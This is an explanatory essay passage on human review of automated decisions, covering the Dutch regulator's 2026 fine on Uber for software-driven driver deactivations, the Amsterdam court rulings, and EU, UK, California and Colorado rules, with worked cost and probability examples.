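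Requiring a clinician to decide may also change little where clinicians already sign the denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, in which the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. No doctor can exercise the judgement medical law expects in that time. To find out whether clinicians were really deciding, a regulator would have to ask how long they spent on each case, what records they opened, and what happened to those who approved more care than the software predicted.

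## Deactivated Uber drivers and the test for human review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber 824.99 million euros for letting software block drivers' accounts. The AP rejected Uber's claim about the drivers it permanently removed from its app, which is similar to UnitedHealth's claim that a physician makes every denial of care. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

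### How drivers lost their accounts

The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and drivers whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software blocked the driver permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn through Uber. CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of suspected fraud: taking a detour to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

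In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million euros in 2024, for transferring data outside the European Union.

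The AP found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions. The CNIL attributes this to "the complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. According to Mondaq, the AP's view was that Uber could have reviewed the decisions, but only an effective review that could change the outcome would have counted. A company therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by having an employee merely confirm the software's decision.

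The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Newman (2026) explains in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that this kept them from properly understanding and challenging what had happened. Suppose that Karim, a driver, goes around a street closed for roadworks, and the software treats the longer route as a fraudulent detour. The location data are accurate, so he has no false entry to correct. He could easily explain the route if he knew which trip the software had flagged, but if the message only accuses him of fraud, he has to guess among several hundred trips.

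### Uber's defence and its appeal

Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. Uber and the AP therefore disagree about who made the decisions to deactivate drivers permanently, and records of individual cases could settle that. Uber does not seem to deny that software acted alone in temporary suspensions, so its better argument there is that a short suspension does not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. That depends on the driver, because two days without work may cause a full-time driver to miss a rent payment but only inconvenience someone who drives at weekends.

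Letting drivers dispute a suspension does not address the main finding. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. A later review may correct an automated decision, but the driver has already lost income by then. Under Article 22, a company may decide automatically and offer human intervention afterwards only if one of the article's exceptions applies, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract.

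Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one year and one of the two grounds, so it excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

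The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. European regulators may fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, which puts the maximum at 1.78 billion and the actual fine at 1.85 per cent of turnover. Uber has a point that turnover does not measure harm, but a company of this size might well find a fine equal to the drivers' losses cheaper than employing reviewers. If each of the 126 drivers lost 20,000 euros, for example, that fine would be about 2.5 million euros.

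IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber has also said it discontinued the practices years ago. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped. This may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it does not help drivers who lost work at the time. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Newman expects the appeals could take several years. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging,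 close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

The AP found no human involvement. Three years earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered what happens when a company says it does use human reviewers. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, brought three cases against Uber and its rival Ola (International Employment Lawyer's *Uber and Ola lose digital rights claims Amsterdam court*). They wanted to know what data the companies held about them and how the companies' software used it.

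In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion, that a specialist team then examined it, and that at least two employees on the team had to agree before a driver was deactivated. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it and described the human review as little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what the employees knew or what they based their agreement on. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers received a notice that they had broken Uber's terms by committing fraud, and that nobody contacted them personally.

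Requiring two people to agree is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because two reviewers who look at the same flag and map, like two physicians with similar training, will tend to make the same mistakes. If neither asked Karim about his route, neither would know about the closed street.

The Court of Appeal also sensibly put the burden of proof on Uber. A driver cannot prove that nobody seriously considered his case, because he did not see the review. Uber could have produced the reviewers' notes, their training records and examples of suspicions they had rejected. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the judges looked at the facts of the review instead of accepting that a "human in the loop" was enough.

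The court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers enough information to challenge the decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, explains that this information included the factors Uber had taken into account and their weighting "at an aggregate level". From the weighting, a driver could learn, for example, that detours counted for more than cancelled trips. He would still need the record of his own trips to find the detour in question.

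The second Uber case was about everyday decisions. WageIndicator lists requests for information about batched matching, which pairs drivers with passengers; upfront pricing, which sets the fare before the trip; and how Uber worked out average ratings. In the third case, the information included the score Ola used to estimate the likelihood that a driver was committing fraud. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) says the court largely granted the drivers' requests.

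Uber argued that trade secrets justified withholding the information, but Eurofound reports that the court rejected this argument for information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. The CJEU was more cautious when it later ruled for CK, the woman refused a phone contract. Under that ruling, a court or regulator can examine the trade secret and decide how much of it the person may see. An Amsterdam driver who asked for the same information today might therefore receive less of it or wait longer.

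The drivers won in court but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling for two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that Uber again relied on trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed decisions arising from "very specific circumstances". Uber should have been able to describe those circumstances to the two drivers if they were as specific as it claimed.

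### What makes a human review count

Together, several legal texts require a reviewer to see the relevant facts, understand the limits of the output, have the authority and time to change it, and sometimes do so. No single text contains all of these requirements.

**The relevant facts.** Guidelines on Article 22 that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. For a low rating, this means more than the average. Suppose that a platform blocks drivers whose average over the last 100 ratings falls below 4.60. Karim has 88 five-star ratings and 12 one-star ratings, so his average is

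(88 × 5 + 12 × 1) / 100 = 4.52.

Four of the passengers who gave him one star complained only about the fare, which the platform sets. Without those four ratings, his average would be 448/96, or 4.67, and he would keep his account. A reviewer who sees only his 4.52 average can check only that it is below 4.60. The reviewer would have to read the comments to see that four of the ratings concern the platform.

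For suspected fraud, even the platform's complete records may not be enough. They show that Karim took a longer route but not that the street was closed, so the reviewer has to ask him why. This is why the lack of personal contact in the Amsterdam case matters so much.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that employers use to evaluate workers or decide whether to end their contracts. The list also covers self-employed people.

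Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Article 14 will then mostly govern how a provider designs its system, so a button marked "reverse" may satisfy it. A separate article makes the company that uses the system responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A program that only blocks anyone below a fixed average may not count as an AI system. If it doesn't, neither article would protect Karim, although he would lose his income in the same way.

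A reviewer can know the limits of the output without seeing the source code. They would learn a good deal from the share of last year's detour flags that were false and a list of situations where the software often gets routes wrong. Karim's reviewer could then recognise roadworks as a common cause of false alarms and ask about them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, is the most explicit about reviewers' authority. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing so. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplined care coordinators who departed from its predictions, and a similar protection would address that practice.

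None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so a platform could comply with everything else while leaving its reviewers no time to think. Suppose software flags 600 drivers a day and five employees each spend seven hours reviewing the flags. They have three and a half minutes per driver, which is enough time to look at a map but not to reach Karim, hear his explanation and check it. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the platform needs 22 reviewers. A regulator could calculate this from staffing records without knowing anything about the software.

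**A willingness to disagree.** In March 2025 the AP published draft guidance for consultation under which reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, as PPC Land describes. A reviewer who never disagrees is a warning sign, but how serious a sign depends on the number of cases. Suppose that 2 per cent of flags are false and that a good reviewer would recognise all of those. The probability that she would have no reason to overrule any of 20 flags is

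0.98²⁰ = 0.67,

so 20 confirmations in a row are quite normal. For 500 flags the probability is about 0.00004. A team that has confirmed 500 in a row either works with software that is wrong far less often than 2 per cent of the time or is missing its mistakes.

The opposite inference is much less reliable. A team that overrules 5 per cent of flags may be overruling the wrong ones, like the southern office in the earlier example of three offices using the same tool. The AP's wording is therefore better than a quota, because the test is whether reviewers disagree when they should, which a random audit could check.

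### The Platform Work Directive's rules on blocked accounts

For drivers, the directive goes further than the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise written answer. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer compensation.

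Under these rules, a person would have had to make the decision before Karim lost access, he would have learned the reason the same day, and he could have told somebody about the roadworks. The directive also applies to decisions that an automated system merely supports, so a platform would gain less by adding a nominal reviewer. Under the GDPR, adding one might take the decision outside Article 22 and deprive the driver of the right to contest it.

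Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late August, IO+ reported that they were still doing so. Because a directive binds governments, workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has passed a law. If a state missed the deadline, its drivers would have to rely on Article 22 in the meantime, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

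### Laws that allow the decision and add a review

Other legislators let companies automate more decisions and rely on review afterwards, as the United Kingdom did in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British companies can now use their legitimate interests to justify automated decisions, which EU law does not allow. They must still tell people about these decisions and give them a way to contest the outcome and obtain human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

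California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies that already use automated systems to make these decisions must comply from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and work, including the suspension of independent contractors. A person can opt out of an automated decision, but in many cases a company need not offer an opt-out if it lets her appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

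The three laws give a person different things to work with:

| | What the company tells her | What she may submit | What the reviewer must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Written reasons by the day a block takes effect | A request for review, and her account of the facts to a contact person | No list, but the answer must be precise and substantiated |
| United Kingdom | Information about automated decisions concerning her | Her own representations | The Act gives no list |
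| California | A notice before the system is used and, on request, its logic and how it affected her | Information in support of her appeal | The output and other relevant information, including hers |

California defines the reviewer's task most clearly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and must analyse it alongside any other relevant information, so confirming that the software ran correctly is not enough. If Karim drove in Los Angeles, he could send a photograph of the closed street, and a reviewer would have to take it into account. The British Act also entitles him to send the photograph, but it is less clear about what the reviewer must do with it. Regulators or courts may clarify this.

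California's rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. If an employee understands the output, analyses it with the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, the driver gets no notice or appeal under the rules. This is reasonable if the employee really does all that, but the company is the first to judge whether she does, and a driver who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that it judged wrongly. The rules therefore give companies an incentive to overstate the employee's role, and Article 22 creates a similar one. The Platform Work Directive mostly avoids this problem by giving workers reasons and a review whether or not an employee has this role.

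Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. The original required a company to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct false data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The new law is similar in outline. Correcting data would help a driver whose file contained someone else's one-star ratings, but Karim's data are accurate. Human review is the one safeguard he can use, and an exception for reviews that are not feasible could remove it.

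### Reviewing before a block or after it

The strongest argument for blocking drivers before reviewing their cases is that fraud continues during the review. But honest drivers who are blocked lose income, and many will not appeal, which is the strongest argument against it. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers, of whom 800 have cheated and 200 are honest. A block lasts 14 days unless somebody lifts it. An honest driver loses 100 euros for each day blocked, a cheating driver who keeps working costs passengers and the platform 50 euros a day, and each review costs 20 euros.

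Suppose the platform can follow one of three procedures. In the first, it blocks everyone at once and reviews only appeals. Sixty honest drivers and 80 cheating ones appeal, and after five days the reviewers decide all 140 appeals correctly. In the second, it reviews every case before blocking anyone. This takes two days, and the reviewers recognise 150 of the 200 honest drivers and wrongly clear nobody. In the third, it blocks everyone at once, but reviewers examine every case within a day, as accurately as in the second.

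| Procedure | Cost of reviews | Income lost by honest drivers | Fraud during the review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at once, review appeals | 2,800 | 226,000 | 0 | 228,800 |
| Review everyone, then block | 20,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 170,000 |
| Block at once, review everyone within a day | 20,000 | 85,000 | 0 | 105,000 |

Reviewing appeals is by far the cheapest procedure for the platform, because most of the cost falls on the 140 honest drivers who never appeal. Some people do not appeal because they do not know they can. According to PPC Land, the AP found in 2026 that almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

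The third procedure has the lowest total cost here, but it fits European law least well. The AP treated even temporary blocks as automated decisions, and the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on any suspension. If each cheating driver cost only 10 euros a day, the second procedure would cost 106,000 euros, almost the same as the third, and a human would decide before anyone lost access. Below about 9.4 euros a day, the second procedure would be cheaper.

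A platform could lawfully get most of the third procedure's benefit by having someone on duty make a quick but real decision to suspend, then reviewing the case fully with the driver's help. The quick decision could become a formality, as the Amsterdam court found Uber's review to be. It would be safer to reserve this approach for cases where waiting could do serious harm, such as when a passenger reports an assault.

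Review before the decision also has a weakness that the table only partly shows. The reviewer has not yet heard from the driver, which is why I assumed that reviewers would miss 50 honest drivers. A platform can reduce that number by sending the driver its evidence and asking for an explanation before anyone decides. If this let reviewers recognise 180 honest drivers instead of 150, honest drivers' lost income under the second procedure would fall from 70,000 to 28,000 euros. If it also took an extra day, fraud would cost passengers and the platform another 40,000 euros, so the combined total would fall by only 2,000 euros.

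The choice is much easier for low ratings. An average falls over weeks or months, so another few days of driving will rarely do much harm. The platform can warn the driver, show him the ratings and comments, and let him answer before a person decides whether he should lose his account. He should still be able to appeal afterwards, preferably to somebody who did not make the original decision, since even a careful reviewer may misjudge which complaints were the driver's fault.
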